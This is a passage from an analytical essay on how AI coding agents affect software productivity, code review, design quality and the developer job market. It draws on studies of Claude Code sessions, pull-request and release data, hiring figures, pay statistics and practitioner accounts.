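These figures allow for differences in the kind, subject and estimated value of the work, the month, and whether the user worked in software. Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate, so a working grasp of the task seems nearly as useful as mastery.

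Occupation made less difference. People in software occupations reached verified success in 34% of sessions that produced code, and everyone else in 29%. The rates of at least partial success were 89% and 88%. Managers did slightly better than software workers on verified success, though Anthropic notes that managers may be more likely to tell Claude when they are satisfied.

### How the scoring affects the results

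Precise directions raise the expertise rating, so they may explain part of the link between expertise and success. That would support the view that stating intent clearly remains an important skill, but it wouldn't show that knowledge of accounting or medicine helps.

Verified success has a similar problem. A user who tells Claude to run the tests looks more expert, and passing tests provide the hard evidence that verified success requires. Two sessions with equally good results could therefore get different scores for both expertise and success. This can't easily explain why novices also did worse on the looser measure of success, which doesn't require such evidence. But the success and expertise ratings come from the same transcripts, and a user whose session is going badly may look inexpert because they keep complaining in general terms.

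Anthropic checked some of the classifications against automatic records. More than 90% of the sessions that its model labelled as creating or changing code did contain code changes. Expertise and success are much harder to check. For those, Anthropic reports that its classifiers agreed with a strong reference model in the majority of sessions. This is fairly weak evidence of accuracy, because a majority could be little more than half and two models can make the same mistake.

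Anthropic concludes that domain expertise, rather than skill at coding, makes people effective with Claude Code. The expertise rating isn't enough to show this, because knowing a codebase well also raises the rating. The comparison between occupations is better evidence, but a manager may be a former programmer, and people outside software who choose to use a coding agent are probably unusual. They also pick their own tasks. In the Zürich experiment, where everyone had the same tasks, students who knew more about computing did better.

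The 70% figure depends on which decisions the model identified. Suppose it lists ten planning decisions in the clinic's session and credits seven to the practice manager. If Claude also made five others without mentioning them, such as whether patients can cancel after surgery, the manager made seven out of fifteen, or 47%. The measure also gives a refund policy the same weight as a button's label. And some of the user's decisions may be answers to questions that Claude raised, as in SWE-Clar.

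Anthropic left out automated use, in which agents run without a person in the conversation, though it describes this as a substantial share of activity. People presumably make fewer of the decisions in automated use, so 70% is probably too high for coding agents in general. Anthropic also sells Claude Code and benefits if customers believe both that anyone can use it and that their own expertise remains valuable.

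### Whether people are handing over more of the planning

Anthropic's main report gives only a seven-month average for users' share of planning decisions, so it doesn't show whether that share fell. A fall would be strong evidence that agents are taking over judgement. The trends it does report are less direct evidence. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, and the estimated value of an average session rose by 27%. Success rates rose for both software workers and everyone else, and the gap between them stayed at five points.

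Even a monthly series could mislead, because people's tasks were changing. Suppose users make 60% of the planning decisions on small tasks and 80% on large ones, and large tasks grow from half to four-fifths of sessions. The users' average share rises from 70% to 76% although nobody has changed how they work. If users also hand the agent another six percentage points of the decisions on tasks of both sizes, the average stays at 70% and the change doesn't show. Researchers would need to compare similar tasks over time.

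Anthropic also suggests watching whether expertise starts to make less difference to success, which would probably mean that models are supplying judgement that users now bring. The data end in April 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released considerably better models, so the split may already be out of date.

### A company that set out to double its output

If agents make most of the execution decisions, people should be able to produce more software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that AI should double productivity within a year. The target was measured in merged *pull requests*, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before merging them into the main version. An active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests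 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when AI wrote about 90% of the pull requests.

To estimate AI's contribution, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among coworkers in the same months. They estimated that AI multiplied output by about 1.5 at the level of use reached in April 2026. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once, so AI may or may not have caused it. Estimates of the average gain from adopting AI range from 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method.

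The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Developers also produced more than twice as many new features, so they probably weren't just padding the count with routine changes, though none of this shows that customers wanted the features.

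Code review changed much more than the target showed. Pull requests more than tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company had about 310 in April 2026. On that scale, the number with a written comment from a reviewer rose from about 39 to 65, so people were carefully reviewing more pull requests than before. But the number that no other person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

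He and colleagues found no sign that quality suddenly collapsed. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers didn't follow AI-written changes with an unusual number of bug fixes. These results are reassuring about faults that somebody notices quickly, but they are weak evidence about design, because nobody would undo a copied booking module that works.

Managers gained the most from adopting AI, about 86%, probably because many had been writing little code. Developers at other levels all gained by broadly similar amounts. AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. This pattern is consistent with the slowdown in METR's 2025 trial, although the company's newer projects also used more modern technology.

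### How much the lost review matters

Other organisations have reduced human review too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public projects from 224 organisations involved in AI. People reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests, and the rate for those with visible AI involvement was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. Among people classed as fleet operators, the review rate fell to below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use.

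*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human review was never a good safeguard for design, because reviewers mostly comment on style and small defects. It recommends using design documents and separate architecture reviews instead, and bringing people in when an agent flags a change as uncertain or risky. Its criticism of human review is plausible and would explain why the company's coarse measures of quality stayed level. But an agent can flag only the risks it recognises, and the agents in the earlier experiments often failed to notice that a request was missing something.

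### From more code to more software

Customers buy finished software, so whether AI leads to more of it is a better test than the number of pull requests. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), the working paper that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, studies more than 100,000 developers on GitHub using public records and Microsoft's data on who used which tools. It compares three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. The table shows the effect of each on activity 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A *commit* is a saved bundle of related code changes, and a *release* is a packaged version of a program.

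| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside a developer | Agents working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured |

Adding up the columns gives the headline result, about 180% more commits but only 30% more releases.

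To separate the effect of AI from the burst of activity that often comes with a new tool, Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. They also applied the method to two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect, and Docker, which packages software to run the same way on different computers, raised commits by 23%. The effect of coding agents was several times larger, so it probably isn't just a burst of activity from adopting a new tool.

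The 180% is an average of individual percentages, which gives people who rarely write code as much weight as full-time developers. Among the most active quarter, the three effects add up to only about 90%. The release figure is also uncertain. It covers only the minority of developers who had published a release shortly before adopting AI, and the effect was 29% for Claude Code but close to zero for the two other agents with separate estimates. A team that publishes on a fixed monthly schedule would show no increase, however much it added to each release.

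### What the shrinking gains imply

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. It applies the idea behind the O-ring model to a chain of stages. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by *A* and nothing else changes, the output of the next is multiplied by

(0.75 × *A*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

The 0.75 and the power of −3 come from fitting the model to the autocomplete results. The −3 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for human effort at the next stage.

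Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. The formula predicts that the number of files changed would rise by a factor of 1.54, and the observed factor was 1.51. Applying the formula four more times, through commits, pull requests and projects, gives a 9% increase in releases, compared with the 10% observed. Even if *A* became infinite, releases would still rise by only about 9%, because the later stages already limit nearly all the benefit of faster typing.

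Agents that work alongside developers raised releases by 20%, which is above that ceiling. If the model is roughly right, these agents must have helped with later stages as well as writing code faster. Agents that work alone can prepare whole pull requests, and their effect on pull requests was twice as large as their effect on commits. Agents are already moving into the later stages, so the model gives no reason to think those stages will stay human.

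The two studies disagree about why the gains grow. Demirer and colleagues followed early adopters of Claude Code and found that their output jumped when Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5. They attribute most of the growth to better models rather than practice. The study by He and colleagues found that gains rose with how much developers had used AI, and that users gained no more than non-users after new models came out. If practice explains the gains, directing agents is a skill people can build. But developers who produce more also accumulate more AI use, and only 36 developers still worked without AI after the last model release, which left few people to compare users with. Better models seem the more likely explanation, though practice may contribute.

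### Why the extra software finds so few users

Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps in Apple's store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions more than doubled, and Google's app store recovered somewhat after a long decline. But the total use of each month's new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of these stores. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%.

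Review and integration can explain why code isn't released, but they can't directly explain why a released app has no users, because the app has already passed through those stages. The app may be badly finished, nobody may have wanted it, or people may have no time for another app.

If developers are building the wrong things, someone with better judgement could attract new users and increase the total amount of useful software. But if people's attention is fixed, better choices mostly move users from one app to another. A talented developer would still earn more, but the industry wouldn't need more developers. Demirer and colleagues can't use ratings and downloads to distinguish poor quality from limited attention.

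App stores are also a poor place to look for the benefits of cheaper custom software. A page that lets patients cancel appointments at one clinic never appears in a store, but it can save the receptionists hours every week even if only a few hundred people use it. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that their data leave out business and internal software. Cheap development may matter most for such software, because it doesn't have to compete for the public's attention.

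The company that doubled its pull requests offers some evidence that review is a bottleneck for business software. After allowing for size, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision. The company still doubled its output by handing much of the review to AI, so slow human review delayed the work but didn't set a firm limit on it. Older projects gained less, which suggests that fitting new code into an existing system is difficult. Neither study measured how long people spent deciding what to build, so the claim that this is now the main bottleneck is plausible but untested.

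Estimated gains across all developers are much smaller. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI wrote 29% of US developers' new Python functions and raised their code output by 3.6%. The 3.6% is an average that includes developers who used no AI, while the GitHub study measured the effect on those who adopted it. The paper also found that experienced developers benefited and early-career ones didn't, unlike at the company where gains were similar at most levels.

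### What happens to a project's architecture

Agents that extend their own code in SlopCodeBench gradually make it messier, but real projects also have developers who can reject or tidy what an agent writes. In *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) looked for signs of damage in 74 public Java projects whose developers had started using agents and 77 similar projects with no visible sign of agent use. They measured *architectural smells*, which are problems in how the large parts of a program depend on one another, such as a circle of parts in which none can work without the others.

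In the six months after adoption, the amount of code grew by 12.8% relative to the comparison projects, but the number of smells hardly changed (an estimated rise of 1.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 11%). Smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7% because there was more code with almost the same number of smells, so the fall doesn't show that design improved. Larsen and Moghaddam rightly warn against reading it as a benefit of AI.

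This is moderately good evidence that agents didn't quickly wreck the structure of established projects. But six months is a short time for observing changes in architecture, and the analysis software failed most often on the largest projects. The established projects also already had a structure for agents to follow. An agent starting a new system has to choose the structure itself, and choosing well probably matters more in that case.

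Larsen and Moghaddam contrast their result with an earlier study of 806 projects that adopted Cursor, in which code complexity rose by 41% and automatic warnings by 30%. The code grew by 28.6%, so warnings per line barely changed, but complexity grew faster than the code. Both findings could be true if agents write complicated functions while respecting the boundaries between larger parts, though nobody has tested that explanation.

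Evidence on explicit rules is thinner. Ghimire and Damian also examined 7,480 commits in projects with written rules for agents. Commits with visible agent involvement broke a rule 0.29% of the time, compared with 0.16% for the rest. There were only 14 breaches, so the difference could easily be chance, but new breaches were rare either way.

### Design decisions that nobody reviews

A program can have no architectural smells and still rest on a choice its owner would have rejected. *Architecture Without Architects* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents now make many such choices without anyone reviewing them as design decisions. When a developer asks for a to-do app with user accounts, the agent may take only seconds to choose a database, a login system and a way to host the app, and leave no record of its reasons. Some choices come earlier, from the model the developer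 selects, the templates it starts from, or the way an agent divides the work among other agents.

To illustrate this, Konrad and colleagues had Claude Code build a customer-service chatbot from three different prompts. The first prompt requested a chatbot that answered questions from a list, and produced 141 lines of code in two files. The second also specified the format of the answers and produced 472 lines. The third requested a chatbot that could search documents, look up accounts and pass customers to a person, and produced 827 lines and a database. They present this as an illustration rather than proof, and it is a weak one because the prompts specified different features, and a feature such as account lookup requires more code whoever writes it.

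*Context Before Code* (2026), an account of building two systems with AI, reports that vague prompts often produced code that worked locally but left out necessary structure. The developers had to check for themselves that the system kept each customer's data separate. A user testing their own account would not notice if this separation were missing.

Konrad and colleagues do not measure how many design decisions go unreviewed. At the company that doubled its output, human reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without any written comment, but some of them may have thought hard about the design first. The study of Claude Code sessions can't provide this number either, because the list of decisions may omit choices that never came up in the conversation.

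AI reviewers might catch some of these choices. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) compared two ways of structuring a program and found that the wording of instructions changed the design of only one. An AI reviewer that considered how well the parts belonged together changed both. So a reviewer can change a design where instructions don't, though not necessarily for the better.

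Konrad and colleagues recommend that teams record the design choices an agent makes and review prompts that would require new infrastructure. This would use people's attention better than asking them to read every line. The practice manager couldn't review 800 lines of code, but could read a list of a dozen choices and notice that patients can cancel check-ups after surgery. The list would include that choice only if the agent recognised it as one.

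## What the job market shows

If employers increasingly need people to choose and check designs, that should affect whom they hire and what they pay. Job-market data cover far more employers than any study of coding agents. But the datasets differ in what they count and when they start, so two correct figures can seem to conflict.

Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, counts advertised vacancies. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) combines a count of openings at technology companies with a count of people US companies hired. *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026) looks at the number of employed developers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other employers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects employment ten years ahead in *Software Developers,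 Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indeed Hiring Lab | Software vacancies on Indeed in the US | 24 February 2025 to June 2026 | Up almost 15%, while all vacancies fell 7% |
| Rachitsky | Openings for engineers at over 9,000 technology companies worldwide | The year to November 2026 | Up 2.5% |
| Rachitsky | Software engineers hired in the US | The year to April 2026, against the 2022 peak | 113,000, against 239,000 |
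| Bessen | US software developers in work | Late 2022 to February 2026 | Up by over 400,000, to 2.5 million |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Full-time workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI | November 2022 to June 2026 | 19% below where they would be if they had kept pace with others their age |
| BLS | US software developer jobs | 2025 to 2035 | Projected to grow 10% |

### The rebound in vacancies

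Software vacancies have risen since the launch of Claude Code, the date Indeed Hiring Lab uses as the start of its comparison. In June 2026 they were still about 27.5% below their February 2020 level, while vacancies overall had returned to about theirs.

The rise looks larger because it is measured from near the index's low point. FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*, which republishes Indeed's index with 1 February 2020 set at 100, gives a value of 66.0 for 7 February 2025. The June 2026 level of about 72.5 is only 10% higher. Revisions to the index may explain part of the difference, but vacancies were also falling in the weeks before the launch.

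The contrast with other jobs may be out of date too. The Labor Department counted 7.7 million job openings of all kinds in October 2026, the most since May 2024, according to Inside INdiana Business' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October, most since 2024* (2026).

Indeed Hiring Lab suggests that AI may be switching from destroying jobs to creating them. Between May 2022 and May 2026, vacancies fell most in the occupations most exposed to AI, but in the final year those occupations generally recovered most. An ordinary recovery would also look like this, because the occupations that fell furthest have the most to regain. The decline started before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so AI can't have caused all of it.

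Senior roles accounted for 71% of the growth in software vacancies between May 2025 and May 2026, and roles with AI in the title for 37%, with some vacancies in both groups. The senior figure may not reflect a sudden preference for experience. In a separate analysis, Indeed Hiring Lab classed 69.3% of all software vacancies in early 2026 as senior and only 4.5% as entry-level. If both analyses define "senior" in the same way, the senior share of the growth was only slightly higher than the senior share of all vacancies.

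The larger shift took place earlier, between 2019 and 2025, when the senior share of technology vacancies rose by 9 percentage points while the mid-level share fell by 7.7 and the entry-level share by just over 1. Indeed's algorithm classifies vacancies by their tasks and requirements. Mid-level roles typically require two to four years of experience, and senior roles at least five. The share of vacancies for developers a few years into their careers therefore fell more than the share for beginners, which was already very small.

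### Developers in work, now and in 2035

Bessen finds that the number of developers has grown even as each one produces more. Output per developer, adjusted for software prices, rose 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. This is the best aggregate evidence that demand has so far outpaced productivity, although three years is a short period and Bessen calls the evidence preliminary. Some of the demand comes from companies building AI products and could fade if investment in AI slows.

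Coder employment can grow and still be lower than it would have been without AI. Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto (2026) estimate the difference in *AI and Coder Employment* by calculating how many coders there would be if their share of each industry's workforce had stayed the same. Suppose an industry has 1,000 workers, including 100 coders, and grows to 1,100 workers. With an unchanged share, it would have 110 coders. If it has 104, the shortfall is six. The Decoder reports that the shortfall has grown by about three percentage points a year since ChatGPT's release.

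That method controls for a slump across a whole industry, but not for one that hit coders in particular. A bank that hired too many developers in 2021 and then let their number fall gradually would produce the same pattern. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the method also misses developers who became self-employed.

BLS expects the number of developer jobs to grow from 1,717,800 in 2025 to 1,892,600 in 2035. The 2025 figure is far below Bessen's 2.5 million, but the two evidently count the occupation differently, so the gap does not reflect a collapse in employment. BLS expects 10% growth for developers and 6% for testers, compared with 3.5% for all jobs in its *Employment Projections* (2026). It also expects about 106,100 openings a year for developers and testers together. Only about 18,500 of these come from job growth, and most of the rest come from people changing occupation or leaving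 the workforce.

A year earlier, BLS projected 15% growth for the same group from 2024 to 2034. The new figure is still healthy, but it depends on the strong assumption that productivity and technology will advance much as they have in the past. BLS adjusts for new technology only where the evidence is convincing, as *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains along with that assumption. BLS says the projection isn't a forecast. If agents keep improving at anything like their recent rate, the assumption will probably be wrong, but employment could be either higher or lower than projected.

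### Workers aged 22 to 25

Brynjolfsson and colleagues follow a fixed group of firms that together employ between 3.5 and 5 million people full-time. They divide occupations into five groups by how easily language models could do their tasks. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three. This shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

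Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the researchers found no widespread job losses across the economy. Firms mainly hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, and did not dismiss more of them.

The 19% covers all exposed occupations, including customer service, and many people confuse it with a similar figure for young software developers. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 fell nearly 20% "from 2024". Sivan, summarising the original 2025 version of the Stanford study, puts a 20% fall between October 2022 and July 2025. The earlier start is more likely to be right because it matches the original research. If so, much of the fall could have happened before coding agents were very useful.

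Critics have proposed several other explanations for the gap between exposed and less exposed young workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of them by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, with and without adjusting for other differences.

| Difference allowed for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 points | Very unlikely |
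| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points | Very unlikely |
| Suitability for remote work | 15 points | Very unlikely |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9 points | Possibly |
| All three | 8 points | Yes |

Adjusting for education changes the estimates most, but it is unclear whether this makes them more accurate. If the pandemic damaged students' education, the adjustment removes an effect wrongly attributed to AI. But if AI is best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's real effect. The researchers therefore treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as a range.

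Employment in exposed occupations was also following a different trend before ChatGPT. Young people's employment in them rose 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed jobs by mid-2020, then fell by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the pandemic boom, but the remaining 17 or so are harder to explain as a return to normal.

The biggest problem for the study is that national data show a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the ADP records but only about 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the smaller figure could be chance. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) traces the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. The ADP sample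 also has too many large firms. Still, *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026), a Dallas Fed study, found the same age pattern, with employment declines tracking AI exposure only among younger workers.

The gap barely changes when the Stanford researchers leave out computer occupations. That makes a slump in technology hiring a less likely explanation, but it also means the main result is mostly about people who don't write software.

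They also found that, even after allowing for education, employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice rather than from books. This finding bears more directly on judgement, but the measure of tacit knowledge includes mechanical knowledge and on-the-job training, so it doesn't distinguish skill in software design from skill in mechanical work.

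### Which roles are gaining

The mix of roles is a more direct test. If deciding what to build is the scarce skill, demand should rise for senior engineers and for product managers, who decide what a product should do and which parts to build first. If taste is scarce, demand for designers should rise too.

Rachitsky's figures suggest stronger demand for deciding what to build than for taste. Openings for product managers are at their highest in nearly four years, while design openings are at a record low. Product manager openings have grown by 56% since the start of 2023, compared with 43% for engineers. Engineering openings grew by 29% in 2024 and 15% in 2025 but have since stalled, and there are fewer now than in March.

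Product managers' share of hiring across five core roles rose from 16% in 2021 to 21%, but the number of people hired for each of those roles has been flat or falling. If total hiring halved, for example, companies would hire about a third fewer product managers even with that rise in share. Companies may also want product managers for reasons other than judgement, such as coordinating teams or building prototypes with agents.

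The result for designers suggests that taste may not protect jobs, but it doesn't show that taste has lost value. These designers mostly work on what users see, whereas engineers decide whether to extend or copy a booking module. Agents can also produce screens quickly, so a company might value a designer's taste more than before and still need fewer designers.

Senior engineers have gained share since 2019, but Indeed's figures show little sign that the shift sped up in the past year.

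### Why Indeed and Rachitsky disagree

Indeed's 15% and Rachitsky's 2.5% can both be right, because Indeed covers employers of every kind and Rachitsky covers only technology companies. According to BLS, software publishers employ only 10% of developers, and computer services firms another 29%. Banks and manufacturers could be advertising for developers while technology companies hold back.

The timing also differs. Technology companies' openings were already growing in 2024, but Indeed's index was still falling in early February 2025. Indeed's analysis ends in June 2026, five months before Rachitsky's, so any later slowdown would not appear in it.

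Openings are also a poor guide to hiring. Since January 2024, engineering openings have risen 44% while hires have fallen 17%. Openings can rise without any increase in hiring if jobs take longer to fill. A company that hires 12 engineers a year has one opening at a time if it fills each job in a month, and two if it takes two months. Jobs may be taking longer to fill because great engineers are getting harder to hire, as Rachitsky concludes, or because companies have become more selective. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite research suggesting that generative AI leads employers to post more jobs they don't seriously intend to fill.

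Hiring is better evidence of demand than total employment, and US hiring of software engineers has fallen every year since 2022. The number of employed developers can still grow if fewer leave, and ADP records show both hiring and departures falling across the workforce. The market is therefore much worse for graduates looking for a first job than total employment suggests.

### Pay

If judgement is scarce, people who have it should eventually be paid more. BLS figures for May 2025 show what employers paid for different mixes of work.

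| Occupation | Main work | Median annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and information systems managers | Planning and directing an organisation's computing | $175,140 |
| Software developers | Analysing users' needs, designing and building software | $135,980 |
| Computer systems analysts | Studying an organisation's systems and designing improvements | $105,850 |
| Testers and quality analysts | Finding and reporting defects | $104,300 |
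| Computer programmers | Writing, modifying and testing code | $100,390 |

Developers earn 35% more than programmers, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the market already values pure execution less. But systems analysts, who largely work out what an organisation needs, earn 22% less than developers. Developers, who both decide what to build and build it, are the best paid of the three. These pay gaps also reflect differences in industry and experience, and they existed before coding agents.

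Developers' median pay rose only slightly, from $133,080 in May 2024 to $135,980 a year later, or 2.2% before inflation. Lightcast's *Is AI the end for Software Engineering?* puts the median advertised salary for software engineering above $150,000 and rising, but a shift towards senior vacancies would raise that figure even if no individual job paid more. Similarly, if a firm has five juniors on $90,000 and five seniors on $170,000, and two juniors leave without being replaced, average pay rises from $130,000 to $140,000 even though nobody got a raise.

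In the ADP data, base pay grew somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older developers after ChatGPT came out, though the difference later shrank. Firms may have stopped hiring the lowest-paid juniors, which would raise the average for that age group. Across all occupations exposed to AI, starting pay rose modestly faster for older recruits, which would fit a growing demand for experience. But the data leave out bonuses and shares, which can make up much of a senior developer's pay.

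### Interest rates, overhiring, tax and offshoring

Coding agents can't have caused a slump in software hiring that began in 2022. Interest rates rose from March of that year, which made long-term projects more expensive to fund. Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic, so normal hiring looks weak compared with the 2022 peak. These two causes probably explain much of the early fall, but they explain less of what has happened since, because the gap for young workers kept widening after rates had peaked and the pandemic boom had ended.

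From 2022, a tax change stopped US companies from deducting the full cost of developing software in the year they paid it. A company with $1 million in revenue and $1 million in developers' salaries used to have no taxable profit. Under the new rule it could deduct only a tenth of the salaries in the first year, so it owed tax on $900,000. In July 2025, early in the rebound in job postings on Indeed, Congress restored the full deduction for work done in the US. The tax changes may therefore have contributed to both the fall in postings and the recovery.

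Offshoring is harder to assess. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same gap for young workers in jobs that can't be done remotely, so offshoring can't fully explain the gap across the economy. But developers can work from almost anywhere, so this finding is weak evidence about them. Rachitsky's data on openings are worldwide, while the hiring data cover the United States, so offshoring would widen the gap between the two. However, Rachitsky also finds that technology jobs are concentrating in the San Francisco Bay Area and that remote jobs are at a record low, which would be surprising if companies were offshoring on a large scale.

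### Layoffs blamed on AI

Employers cited AI for 142,393 US job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of the total, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. These figures come from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas, as reported in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). They cover every occupation and rely on the reasons employers gave, which may not be the real ones.

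Narayanan and Kapoor examined three well-known cases:

- Block, a payments company, cut 4,000 jobs in February, and its founder said AI allowed "smaller and flatter teams". The company had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure.
- Snap cut about 1,000 jobs in April and cited AI as the main reason. An activist investor had been demanding savings, and 150 of the cuts fell in various roles in the augmented reality division.
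- Intuit cut 3,000 jobs in May while announcing deals with AI companies. The press linked the two, but the chief executive said that "none of it had to do with AI".

The Intuit case is the clearest. Financial pressure explains why Block and Snap wanted to save money, but AI could still have affected how many people they thought they could do without. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey of over 1,000 executives in which 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI and only 2% had done so because of AI they had put to use. The anticipatory cuts reflect what executives believe, so they are weak evidence of whether agents can replace anyone's judgement.

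Companies attribute far fewer layoffs to automation in legal filings than in press statements. Since March 2025, companies reporting mass layoffs in New York have had to tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed. More than 160 companies filed in the first year, and none ticked it. By late May 2026 only Nespresso had done so, for 46 of the about 25,000 workers covered by the filings, or 0.2%.

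National Law Review suggests that either AI isn't contributing to mass layoffs in New York or companies aren't reporting it. The true figure is probably well above 0.2% and below 21%. Chief executives sound forward-looking when they mention AI to investors, but they gain nothing by ticking a box on a government form and may attract scrutiny. More filings should follow, as Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* reports that California passed its own disclosure law in September 2026. But layoff filings don't count the junior developers whom companies decided not to hire, and the main change in the payroll data is reduced hiring.

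### Judgement is not a job title

Vacancies that count as senior engineering jobs may not all be mainly for judgement about what to build. One company may want somebody to decide which products to build, while another has already decided and wants somebody to supervise agents and take the blame if the software fails.

Employment can also fall while demand for judgement rises, as in the earlier worked example with an elasticity of 0.5. A boom in orders could create jobs for developers with ordinary judgement. And a practice manager who uses an AI agent to build online cancellation doesn't appear in data on software vacancies.

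Better evidence would come from comparing people with the same job title and experience. An employer could ask candidates to pick the better design from each of several pairs of working designs, then later compare the pay and results of those who chose well with the pay and results of those who didn't. If the pay gap grew as agents improved, that would be good evidence that judgement was becoming more valuable. Public job-market data don't include this kind of comparison, and most of the figures end before the strongest models of autumn 2026 came out.

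## What practitioners report and forecasters expect

Developers can start using a new model the day it comes out, so their accounts are more current than payroll records. These accounts are also less reliable. In METR's 2025 trial, developers thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. People also tend to write about experiences that surprised them, and many who write about AI sell tools, training or advice. The most useful part of an account is usually the description of what the person still contributed, because that shows what a later model would have to supply.

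### A file of favourite books

In October 2026, the engineer Cindy Sridharan described creating a file of standing instructions for her coding agent by having Claude read her favourite programming books and blogs, the best open-source projects, and code by the engineers she most respects. She wrote that Claude, given proper instructions, constraints and context, "now writes better code than me, almost always".

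Sridharan still chose the sources, explained the constraints and judged the results. A later model could take over much of the work of choosing sources, since it could infer whom she admires from the code she accepts and rejects. Unwritten constraints are harder to infer. Her judgement of the results is the weak point in her evidence, because code in the style of engineers she admires will probably look good to her, whether or not it is easier to change. A blind comparison of Claude's code with and without the file would help to settle this.

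In *Every Trick in the Book*, Calçado (2026), who advises companies on software architecture, thinks most people who replied to her missed the point when they called the file useless because it contained nothing new to the model. Books on good software contradict one another, and a model with information on every documented way to connect a program to a database still has to choose one for the application at hand. Without guidance, models usually copy the existing code's pattern or, if they find none, write the simplest version that works. But the copied pattern may be old code that the team has been trying to remove for years, and the simple version may lack basic safeguards because the agent never found the safer tool the team had already built.

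Calçado concludes that the instructions people leave for agents are taste applied to a particular context. He thinks people acquire taste by studying different approaches and learning when each fits, and he denies that it is inborn.

Not all of Calçado's examples support a lasting role for people. An agent that misses the team's safer tool has searched badly, and a better agent would find it. An agent that copies unwanted old code lacks information about the team's plans, which the team could supply in one sentence. Calçado has also helped automate writing instructions. In 2024 he worked on a code-review tool that could infer a company's conventions from its past changes, its reviewers' comments and what its engineers accepted. He points out that such a tool needs something to learn from, so people have to make a choice before an agent can learn it. But they may not have to make the same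 choice many times. Calçado also limits his own prediction to the period before "the next big leap in AI".

### Ten years of payments experience

An anonymous engineer who blogs as the human in the loop gives a gloomier account in *LLMs are eroding my software engineering career and I don't know what to do* (2026). A finance company hired the engineer partly for their specialist experience in payments and bookkeeping. One of their first projects was to rework an old online payment system. Their manager complained that the design documents were taking too long and told them to use more AI. With some steering, the models could already structure such a system, including how to avoid charging a customer twice. The engineer had thought people could only learn this through years of practice.

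The engineer saw the same change in debugging. The engineer estimates that Claude 4.5 solved about 60% of bugs when given an error report and some context, and that mid-2026 models solve about 90% at the first attempt, including some the engineer couldn't have solved. The engineer still reviews the code and steers the agent, but thinks any senior engineer with a model could now do the same.

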